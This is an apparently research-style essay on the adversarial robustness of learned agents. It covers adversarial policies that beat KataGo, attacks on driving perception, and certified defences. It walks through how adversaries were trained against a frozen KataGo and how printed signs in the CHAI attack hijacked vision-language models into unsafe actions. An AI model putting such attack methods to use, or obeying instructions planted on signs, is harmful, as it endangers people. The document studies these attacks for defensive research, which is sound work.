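KataGo's neural network has two main outputs for any board position: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search program uses both to look ahead. It tries a promising move, then a promising reply, and runs the network on the resulting position. Each position it examines counts as one *visit*, and it may use thousands of visits to choose a single move. Without search, KataGo plays directly from the network's move probabilities.

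In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator describes its training as a feedback loop. The network plays better with search than without it, so KataGo plays many games against itself using search. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the side that won. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

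Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search was about as good as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than the best humans.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

The attacker needs a copy of KataGo that no longer learns. Wang and colleagues assume *grey-box* access, meaning the attacker can query the victim's network but cannot read its weights. Anyone who can download a program has at least this much access to it.

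The adversary learns much as KataGo does, except that it plays against the frozen copy instead of itself. When it searches ahead, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for the replies. It trains only on positions where it is about to move, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

A new network with random weights would lose almost every game against KataGo and learn little about how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore started training their adversary against an early, weaker version, which was available because the project publishes its whole training history. Each time the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and finally to the latest one with increasing amounts of search.

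The adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without looking ahead, even when KataGo was using thousands of visits. Simulating KataGo's search exactly would have been far slower, and this crude model worked well enough in most of the experiments.

Someone could beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program, which would not be evidence about KataGo's robustness. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues matched their adversary against human amateurs, and the amateurs won. KataGo beats professionals, so an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

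### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass at the wrong moment. The trick depends on the scoring rules. Human players usually agree which stones are hopelessly trapped and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, nobody removes trapped stones, and an empty area earns points only if stones of a single colour surround it.

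The adversary takes one corner and scatters a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo passes instead, as if it had already won. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for the large areas that still contain enemy stones.

KataGo failed at the game it had trained to play, although a Go player might call this winning on a technicality, since KataGo would have won under the usual human scoring. The failure was shallow, because even a little search made the trick less reliable. At eight visits, the adversary won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and 15% if it did not.

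The remedy was a fixed rule that forbids KataGo to pass while a pass could still affect the result. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same adversary. The rule barely weakened its ordinary play. With both versions using 2,048 visits, KataGo with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it.

### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule. It exploits a different weakness, which also remains when KataGo searches deeply. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a large ring. The adversary then encloses the ring from outside and slowly fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could make the ring safe by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary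 captures the ring and wins.

The table gives the results. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The 95.7% corresponds to 1,007 wins. Only fifty games were played at ten million visits, so the adversary's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The win rate clearly falls as visits increase, so search helps. But ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary still won most of the games.

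KataGo misjudged its position for most of a typical lost game, estimating its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture.

KataGo lost through a persistent error, whereas in the left turn one or two wrong actions were enough to cause a crash. KataGo had dozens of moves in which to save the ring and made the same mistake at each of them. Extra chances to recover do not help an agent that keeps making the same error. The final capture still fits premise 3 because it is irreversible.

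### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player whom amateurs can beat should not win any games at this level. The adversary was also working from wrong predictions throughout, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

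People were far better at transferring the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the ring without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. The strategy may not require great skill, since a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a player ranked 5 kyu, well below expert level, who also reported success.

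The human results matter for security because Pelrine had no access to the victim's network and needed only the idea behind the attack. An attacker could therefore find a weakness in a program open to inspection and use it against a closed one, provided the weakness is general enough to describe.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

KataGo trained only against an opponent that was trying to win. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, which in a two-player game like Go means a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play has no such guarantee. It can cycle between strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to some other one. Some researchers had expected this problem to fade at high levels of skill in games like Go, but the amateurs' wins over the adversary show that it has not disappeared.

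Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. For example, suppose the network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe. Both sides use that network in self-play, so the side that could attack the ring gives the attack a low value and plays elsewhere. The game then rarely reaches the capture that would expose the mistake.

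Rings are also rare, and rules of thumb that work nearly everywhere else fail on them. In the interview, Wu gives the example of judging whether an enclosed empty point really protects a group by checking only the four corner points around it. This is usually enough, but it fails for groups that loop back on themselves. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu has also suggested that KataGo's use of a convolutional network is partly responsible. The layers of such a network mostly combine information from neighbouring points, so it may learn a local way of judging groups that does not extend to large ones.

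Adding the missing examples to KataGo's training stopped the original adversary but did not remove the weakness. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

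### Three defences against new attackers

Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more determined effort to make Go programs robust would succeed. Since Go has no limit like ε, they needed other definitions of robustness. One is *human robustness*, which requires that nobody can lead the program into losing blunders that a human of ordinary skill would avoid. Programs that lose to the ring attack fall far short of this standard, because an amateur can almost always defend against the attack by capturing the stones inside the ring.

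Their study covers three defences:

- *Hand-made positions.* This is KataGo's own remedy, continued for longer and with more examples. The networks came from December 2023 and May 2024.
- *Nine rounds of attack and defence.* The researchers trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the process. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
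- *A vision transformer.* This type of network can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained one from scratch by self-play to find out whether convolution was to blame for the weakness.

They then trained new adversaries against each finished program, as an adaptive attacker would. The table gives the adversaries' win rates.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
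|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
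| Nine rounds | Ring, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

New adversaries could find a weakness in every defence, and except against the transformer, they needed far less computation than their victims had used in training. The victims still play well at the lower visit counts. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

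The gift attack is a new kind of attack in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But Go's rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. This saves a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Its training on rings had not prepared it for this situation.

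KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training data in February 2024. The May network still lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the December network. The later network was not necessarily weaker, since each faced a different adversary. More likely, the December network's adversary had not found the best attack, so the 27% reflects that adversary's limits as much as the strength of the defence.

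The nine rounds of training taught KataGo to beat every adversary it had already faced. At 256 visits, it soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. Later adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside. These variations make little difference to a human defender, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately. The training also weakened its ordinary play, as the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final version with both at 4,096 visits.

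The nine rounds did make additional search a much stronger protection than it had been for the original KataGo. The fresh adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. However, the last adversary in the series still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so the fresh adversary's failure at 4,096 did not mean that the program was safe with that much search.

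The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause. The original adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and an adversary with further training won 78% at 65,536 visits. But this transformer was much weaker than KataGo, reaching the level of top human players only at about 32,768 visits, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would be robust. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports better results for a network that mixes convolution with transformer layers. In 24 games with ring patterns, it cut the adversary's success from 70.4% to 23.9%. However, that test used the existing adversary, and an earlier defense using hand-made positions had also stopped that adversary until it trained further.

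### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The most recent KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and the program has changed a lot since. According to KataGo's website, the first official version with transformer support appeared on 29 July 2026. Self-play began switching to transformers on 25 August, and the strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer.

Those ratings do not show whether the ring attack still works, because they come from games between KataGo networks. According to the website, this may inflate the ratings slightly. The more serious problem for robustness is that a weakness shared by all the networks would hardly affect their results against one another, just as it went unnoticed in self-play. The earlier transformer's losses are another reason not to assume that the new architecture has removed the weakness.

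Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge because of the added examples, but he calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings differ in size, in the number of empty points next to each group and in how many groups are fighting at once, and these factors combine in too many ways to cover by hand. The network seems to need examples of nearly every combination, whereas a person can often grasp the idea from a few. An ordinary player who tries the 2023 trick on today's KataGo will probably fail, but a newly trained adversary might succeed.

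### From the Go board to the road

Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in autonomous vehicles could have dire consequences. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should favour robustness because programs play it far better than people and the opponent has only a limited set of legal moves. The game is also inherently adversarial, so in principle robust play need not reduce ordinary strength. Researchers also knew which attack to defend against. If straightforward defences fail even in Go, robustness will probably be harder still to achieve in open-ended uses such as driving.

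The argument from Go to driving works only if Go is the easier case. Go is easier to describe and practise, but a hidden weakness is also unusually damaging in it. An adversary can spend a hundred moves preparing a position that would never arise between normal players, and can play terribly everywhere else because a single large capture outweighs the other losses. Every Go opponent wants to win, but few drivers want a collision. A driver who did want one would have only a few seconds at a junction, would share the road with people who were not part of the plan, and might be hurt in the crash.

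The type of attack also limits the comparison with driving. KataGo received every board position correctly, so its defeats are not evidence that cars need proofs of robustness to small sensor errors. The closest equivalent on the road is a person who uses visible, perhaps even lawful, manoeuvres to lead a car into a situation it misjudges.

Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but there is some evidence of weaknesses in an agent for another game. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested TiZero, a leading agent for a football simulator, with a program that alters the starting situation of play. The program sorts situations by where the ball is on the pitch and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with other policies. It found varied weaknesses, including one involving the offside rule. Altered starting situations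 are a more natural model for driving than a hostile opponent, since a car can meet an awkward arrangement of traffic that nobody planned.

The Go results do support a narrower lesson about testing, that an agent can do well against ordinary opponents for years and still lose nearly every game to one particular bad player. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their adversaries did. This supports premise 5 and means we can't count on skill alone to make an agent robust. We can't infer from it how often a car would fail, or whether anyone could make it fail at an acceptable risk to themselves.

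A car can also slow down or stop, which usually makes a mistake less harmful, whereas a Go player who passes gives the opponent a free move. But stopping helps only if something detects the danger in time. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until almost the last move, so a rule to stop when that estimate fell would have taken effect too late. A car that brakes only when its own network has low confidence could fail in the same way.

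A separate rule that does not rely on the network's judgement is more promising. The passing exploit is an encouraging example because one fixed rule stopped it completely, with little downside. Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead is a similar rule for driving. But nobody has found an equally simple rule that protects KataGo from attacks involving rings of stones, and a busy junction probably contains some dangers that a simple rule could prevent and others that it couldn't.

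## Physical tests and vehicles in use

Waymo's robotaxis, which already carry passengers, use a check similar to the fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. A neural network proposes a path, and a separate system checks it against physical limits and traffic laws. These cars also provide the clearest public evidence on premise 1, the claim that learned agents make safety-critical decisions.

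### Reinforcement learning in cars on the road

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driving network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Waymo also trains models too large to run in a car and uses them to train smaller ones that fit. Waymo does not say, in this account or in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), how much of the cars' behaviour comes from rewards and how much from recorded driving.

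The separate system, which Waymo calls a validation layer, resembles the safety shields that Schott and colleagues describe. It is also partly learned, and Waymo names reinforcement learning among its techniques. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in Waymo's 2025 description, one part of the driving model both generates the car's path and produces signals for checking it. If a false object enters the model before that point, the same error might affect the check. But the cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so a false object would usually have to appear in the data from more than one kind of sensor.

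Tesla gives less detail. Its release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in the training of the driving network. Tesla added rewards for proactive safety around small animals and trained the network on difficult traffic-light cases from customers' cars. Version 15 began to reach customers in November 2026. The driver still has to watch the road at all times, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* describes this version as the software that already runs in Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company neither defines such an intervention nor gives the baseline. Even a well-defined figure would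 describe ordinary driving, not driving under attack.

There is less public evidence about other companies. The British company Wayve began with a prototype car that learned to drive in a day. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, Wayve's chief executive calls the prototype a breakthrough in reinforcement learning. Nissan plans to mass-produce cars with Wayve's system from fiscal year 2027, according to Microsoft, but the early prototype is not evidence of how Wayve trains that system.

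*Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents AlpaGym, a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA that lets developers use reinforcement learning in simulation. AlpaGym can train NVIDIA's Alpamayo family of driving models, which is at the core of the company's work on the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class. In the smaller Mercedes CLA, NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system alongside the learned system. None of this establishes that the network in either car was trained with reinforcement learning.

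Road tests of individual policies add little evidence. For example, kashyap7x reports on Substack that a policy trained with a reinforcement learning stage drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a manual intervention. If we treat each kilometre as an independent trial, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of one intervention every 67 kilometres.

Premise 1 therefore holds for Waymo, whose cars have no driver to correct a mistake, and in a weaker form for Tesla's supervised cars. But both companies use reinforcement learning for only part of the training. Most of the agents that crashed in simulators had learned from rewards alone and had no second system to check their decisions, so their crash rates do not apply to these vehicles.

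### The 2019 lane test

Papers on robustness often support premise 4 with the example of a Tesla that changed lanes because of marks on the road. The example comes from Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The lab tested a Model S with software from 2018. Researchers stuck small markings on the ground at a junction and approached them in Autosteer, the mode that keeps the car in its lane. The car mistook the markings for a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The report describes a single staged scenario and gives no success rate.

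The network that finds lane lines in camera images failed. As far as the researchers could reconstruct from Tesla's software, a separate controller then steered by those lines, and most of its code consisted of fixed strategies. The controller steered correctly for the lane it received, and the researchers describe no reinforcement learning agent. The test therefore shows that marks on a road can cause errors in a car's perception, but it is not evidence that a learned driving policy is fragile.

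The researchers also tried to make the car fail to detect a real lane line. They succeeded only with conspicuous patches that they expected a driver to notice. They suspect that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. If so, that training may have made the network better at detecting real lines but also more likely to mistake a few marks for a lane.

An experiment with the car's automatic wipers shows how digital and physical attacks differ. A network judges from a camera image whether the windscreen is wet. The researchers altered the image inside the car's computer and raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 with changes that people could hardly see. They could not reproduce this attack physically, because nobody outside the car can set every pixel of a camera image. They had to develop a different, plainly visible picture and show it on a screen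 in front of the car.

In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its summary, Tesla dismissed the lane test as no real-world concern because a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time. That argument assumes an attentive driver, so it does not apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Experts cited in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said the test fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. But in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a later study with extensive experiments on a Tesla Model S, very unobtrusive markings again made the lane detection module detect a lane that did not exist.

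### Signs that give orders

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which can read signs. CHAI, an attack by Luis Burbano and colleagues, exploits this with signs whose wording the model treats as an instruction. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, a vision-language model for driving, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

The DriveLM test measured the model's decisions about driving scenes and involved no physical car. In one example, the decision changed from braking to turning left while pedestrians were crossing. The Decoder does not report whether the researchers then simulated the car's motion, so 81.8% is not a collision rate.

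The researchers simulated the motion of a drone that had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs. A sign made it choose the roof crowded with people in 68.1% of tests. The rate rose to 92% in a *closed loop*, where the agent's actions change what it observes next. The researchers also placed printed signs in front of a real robotic vehicle, and these misled it more than 87% of the time under varying light and viewing angles. In one case the model identified an obstacle and the risk of collision, but still concluded from the sign that it was safe to continue.

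None of these targets was a reinforcement learning agent. They were models that follow written instructions, and the attack gives them a false instruction rather than distorting their measurements. A limit ε on pixel changes hardly describes this attack, because a legitimate sign of the same size would change the image just as much. Waymo's cars also use a vision-language model, but Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and uses its own for hints about unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A deceptive sign might therefore influence such a car's route more easily than its braking.

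### Stripes that change the distance

A pattern can mislead a system that does not read at all. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures the shift between them, which is larger for nearer objects:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, a shift of 20 pixels between the two images means a distance of 15 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match one stripe with its neighbour. It then measures 25 pixels and places the object at 12 metres, or measures 15 pixels and places it at 20 metres.

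Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system behind that vehicle underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site. The university gives no success rates, and the target was again perception, not a reinforcement learning agent.

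Rampazzi stresses that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker. This is the accidental version of premise 4, and the error is systematic, since the same fence may mislead every car that passes it. Rampazzi's team changed the depth software so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids the wrong match. The evidence does not point to certificates for the driving policy as the first remedy, because in the example above the set of false observations would have to allow errors of several metres, and no policy can drive well if an obstacle might be 12 or 20 metres away.

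### False numbers at real junctions

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, examined the driving decision itself. They trained three networks to plan a car's path, using recordings from junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each network takes 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users, and returns the next 20 steps of the path.

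The researchers then ran the networks in an Audi Q8 on live data at three crossings. The networks never controlled the car. A program altered their input, and the researchers compared the path the networks planned with the one the car took. Because the test was open-loop, later observations could neither correct a mistake nor make it worse.

Without an attack, the planned end point was less than 9 centimetres from the true one. FGSM attacks raised this error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, and PGD attacks to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres.

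Two of the networks learned to imitate recorded driving. The third used a method related to reinforcement learning, in which a second network learns to distinguish planned paths from recorded ones and the planner learns to fool it. All three learned only from recordings, not by acting and observing the results, so unlike the agents attacked in simulators, none was a reinforcement learning agent. The third network was no more robust than the others, which suggests that whether a network learns from rewards or examples matters less for robustness than one might expect.

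Unlike the left-turn experiment, this one has a stated limit of 0.05 on the change to each number in the input. That is five centimetres for a distance in metres, but the same limit applies to quantities with other units, including the curvature of the lane. If the researchers measured curvature per metre, as is usual, a change of 0.05 can turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A car that follows this bend for 20 metres ends up almost 10 metres from where the straight road would have taken it. Errors as large as eight metres could therefore be a sensible response to a badly wrong description of the road. Only attacks on individual quantities can show whether five centimetres of position error would do the same harm, and Mohan, Xie and colleagues leave those for future work.

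### When a deceived component does not deceive the car

Most physical attacks target one component, and the rest of the vehicle may compensate for that component's errors. Ningfei Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this for stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Earlier researchers had designed patterns that hide a stop sign from the object detector, and had measured success on the detector alone. Wang's team tested representative attacks of this type on a complete driving system, and none made the vehicle break a traffic rule.

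An attack with a high success rate on single images can still fail against a moving car. Suppose a car takes 100 pictures of a stop sign while it still has room to brake, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each one. If the pictures were independent and one detection were enough to make the car brake, the attack would succeed with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per picture, the probability would be 37%. An attack's real odds are better than this, because successive pictures are not independent and real systems may require several detections.

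The finding shows weaknesses in those attacks but does not prove that vehicles are safe. Wang's team concluded that the earlier attacks failed because they did not use realistic sizes for the sign as a car approaches and ignored how the vehicle moves and brakes. The team reported that an attack that accounted for both increased violations by around 70%.

Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested commercial products in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some published attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To hide a sign, an attacker must then prevent every detection as the vehicle approaches, whereas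 a fake sign may need to be detected only briefly. As with Tesla's lane recognition, hiding a real object from such a system is therefore harder than getting it to detect a fake one.

Other tests show that the rest of a system does not always help. In the 2019 test, the car went into the wrong lane because, the researchers found, its steering depended on camera-based lane recognition alone. The CHAI attack on the drone worked more often in the closed loop than outside it. Whether a deceived component leads to a crash depends on what else the vehicle measures, how long the deception has to last and what the vehicle does when its sources conflict. Tests of a component, or of an isolated policy in a simulator, cannot measure these factors.

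### Attackers with easier options

An attacker who can rewrite sensor data, as in the junction study and nearly all the simulator experiments, may have simpler ways to cause a crash. The Keen researchers, for example, broke into the car's driving computer and steered the car with a game controller, even when Autopilot was off. Tesla says it fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the researchers reported this work.

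Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call it impractical to assume that an attacker fully controls the environment, because breaking into it takes too much time and computation. Their attack instead uses bystanders that influence the victim through the shared environment, but they tested it only in simulators.

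The objection is strong against attacks that need access to the car's software, although the Keen researchers had to defeat several protections, including message counters, before the car accepted their steering commands. It does not apply to marks on the road, printed signs or projected patterns, which need no access to the car's computer, or to accidental errors, which need no attacker.

No malicious attack of this kind on a vehicle in public service appears to be documented. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the Keen research, but the company was describing its own cars, and its statement doesn't cover later years. A successful attack might also pass for an ordinary perception error. People who wanted to stop driverless cars have used cruder means, as in San Francisco in 2023, when protesters immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their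 bonnets. The probability of a more sophisticated attack therefore remains unmeasured, although it has evidently been low so far.

### What the rules require

European law does not require a proof of robustness before a car goes on sale. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it explicitly mentions adversarial examples. But it does not apply directly to vehicles with *type approval*, the official authorisation a model needs before it can be sold in the EU, because Article 2(2) exempts products under the vehicle laws listed in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new rules under those vehicle laws. Type approval already involves UN Regulation No. 155,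 which requires manufacturers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks to a vehicle and test their countermeasures. The regulation does not specify a perturbation set that a driving network must withstand or require a mathematical certificate. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which include no test against adversarial perturbations.

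## Mathematical certificates and their limits

The certificates that researchers have published concern agents much smaller than a robotaxi's driving network, and they differ in what they guarantee.

### Actions, returns and unsafe states

An *action certificate* guarantees that no false observation within a stated limit changes the agent's action at one step. A *return certificate* guarantees that the expected return over a whole episode stays above a floor under every attack within a stated limit. A *safety certificate* guarantees that no such attack can bring the agent into a state its designers have labelled unsafe, such as a collision.

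An action can be stable under perturbation and still be wrong. A car that accelerates no matter what it observes would receive an action certificate at every step, however large the perturbation set.

Even if the actions are good, action certificates guarantee nothing about an episode unless they cover every step. If they do, an attack within the limit changes none of the actions, so the return and the safety record stay the same. But a single changed action may put the agent in a situation that nobody has certified. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being certified, only about 37% of 100-step episodes would be certified throughout. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one uncertified step makes the resulting bound on the total reward either useless or impractical to compute. Many uncertified steps are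 harmless, though, such as those in Pong while the ball is moving away from the agent.

A return certificate does not guarantee safety either. The TD3 agent in the left-turn experiment would have met a minimum return of 25.5 points, even though it crashed in a fifth of its episodes. Conversely, a car that stays parked may be safe but earn no reward.

### Taking the action with the best worst case

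Certificates for image classifiers usually just flag a decision that a small change could reverse. A flag is little help to an agent, which has to act at every step anyway. Everett and colleagues therefore use the bounds to choose the action. (They call their method CARRL, the name that Wei and colleagues later gave to an unrelated defence for the left turn.)

Their method works with a deep Q-network that is already trained. The true observation must lie within the limit ε of the one received, so the program considers every observation in that range. For each action, it calculates a lower bound on the value the network could assign, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

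Suppose action A has an estimated value of 10 at the observation received, but its value ranges from 2 to 12 over the perturbation set. Action B has an estimated value of 8 and ranges from 7 to 9. An ordinary agent takes A because its estimate is higher. An agent using the method takes B because its worst case is 7, while A's is 2. The method also bounds the value lost by choosing B. This loss is at most 5, because the best action for the true observation is worth at most 12 and B is worth at least 7.

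Finding the exact worst case is too slow for real-time control, because the time it takes can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. The program calculates a looser bound instead. The network's units, called ReLUs, pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. The program works out the range of every unit's input, layer by layer, as RADIAL does in training. A range that lies entirely on one side of zero needs no approximation. If the range includes zero, the program encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines. For an input z between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1).

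The network's output then lies above a linear function of the observation, which is easy to minimise. If each quantity i has its own limit εᵢ, the lower bound is

c − Σᵢ εᵢ|aᵢ|

where c is the value of the linear function at the observation received and aᵢ is its slope for quantity i. The bound is pessimistic. At z = −1 the lower line gives −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and such errors grow as ε increases.

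### Collisions, poles and a displaced ball

Everett and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The adversary could falsify only the other agent's position. The vehicle collided less often as the researchers increased the error the method allowed for. Its return under attack also rose at first, but dropped markedly once the allowance exceeded about 0.2 metres. With an allowance of 2 metres, the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even when its observations were correct. Part of the reason may be that very cautious actions take the vehicle into situations it never encountered in training, where the network's estimates are poor.

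In cartpole, a standard task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, an attack reduced the ordinary agent's score from 200 to 105. When the method's allowance was slightly larger than the attack, the agent scored the full 200 again.

In Pong, the adversary moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. The program tried every position from which the adversary could have moved the ball, ran the network on each resulting image, and chose the action with the best worst-case outcome. It needed no approximation because there were at most a few images to check. Moving the ball changes some pixels by more than any small per-pixel limit allows, as did SHIFT's removal of objects from images. A defence can still cover such visible changes if its designers can list them in advance.

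The calculation is fast for small networks. In the collision task, it took 1.85 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for the network alone. These networks had only two layers of 64 units, but Everett and colleagues report that the running time grows in proportion to network size. Tighter bounds, which are slower to compute, hardly helped, since they led to the same action more than 99% of the time for allowances below 0.1.

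### What the lower bound does not cover

The method limits the loss only as measured by the network's own estimates, so it does not guarantee a minimum actual return. Everett and colleagues assume that training has produced the optimal values. If the estimates could be wrong by up to 2 points, the possible values in the example would run from 5 to 14, and the guaranteed limit on the shortfall would grow from 5 to 9. The researchers suggest widening the bounds this way, but call guaranteeing a trained network's accuracy a major open problem.

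Optimal values also depend on the agent acting well at every later step. An adversary who keeps attacking can prevent that, so the bound for one step does not limit the damage over an episode. Everett and colleagues leave adversaries that plan several steps ahead for future work.

Sensor noise poses a different problem, because a normally distributed error has no maximum. Everett and colleagues suggest an allowance of two standard deviations, which covers 95% of readings. But the probability that 30 independent readings all stay within that allowance is only 21%. Three standard deviations raise it to 92%, but the agent then drives more cautiously.

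The researchers also tested the method against an agent that deliberately steered towards the vehicle. Allowing for error in that agent's position made the vehicle keep its distance, which reduced collisions. The method doesn't guarantee this reduction, because its bounds cover the agent's current position, not what it will do next.

### Averaging over noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives guarantees without tracing ranges through the network. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses it to compute action certificates for deep Q-networks. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, averages the estimated value of each action, and takes the action with the highest average. When the noise is wide, the noisy versions of two nearby observations largely overlap, so a small perturbation changes the averages only slightly, and a small enough one cannot change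 their order.

The certified limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation is

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

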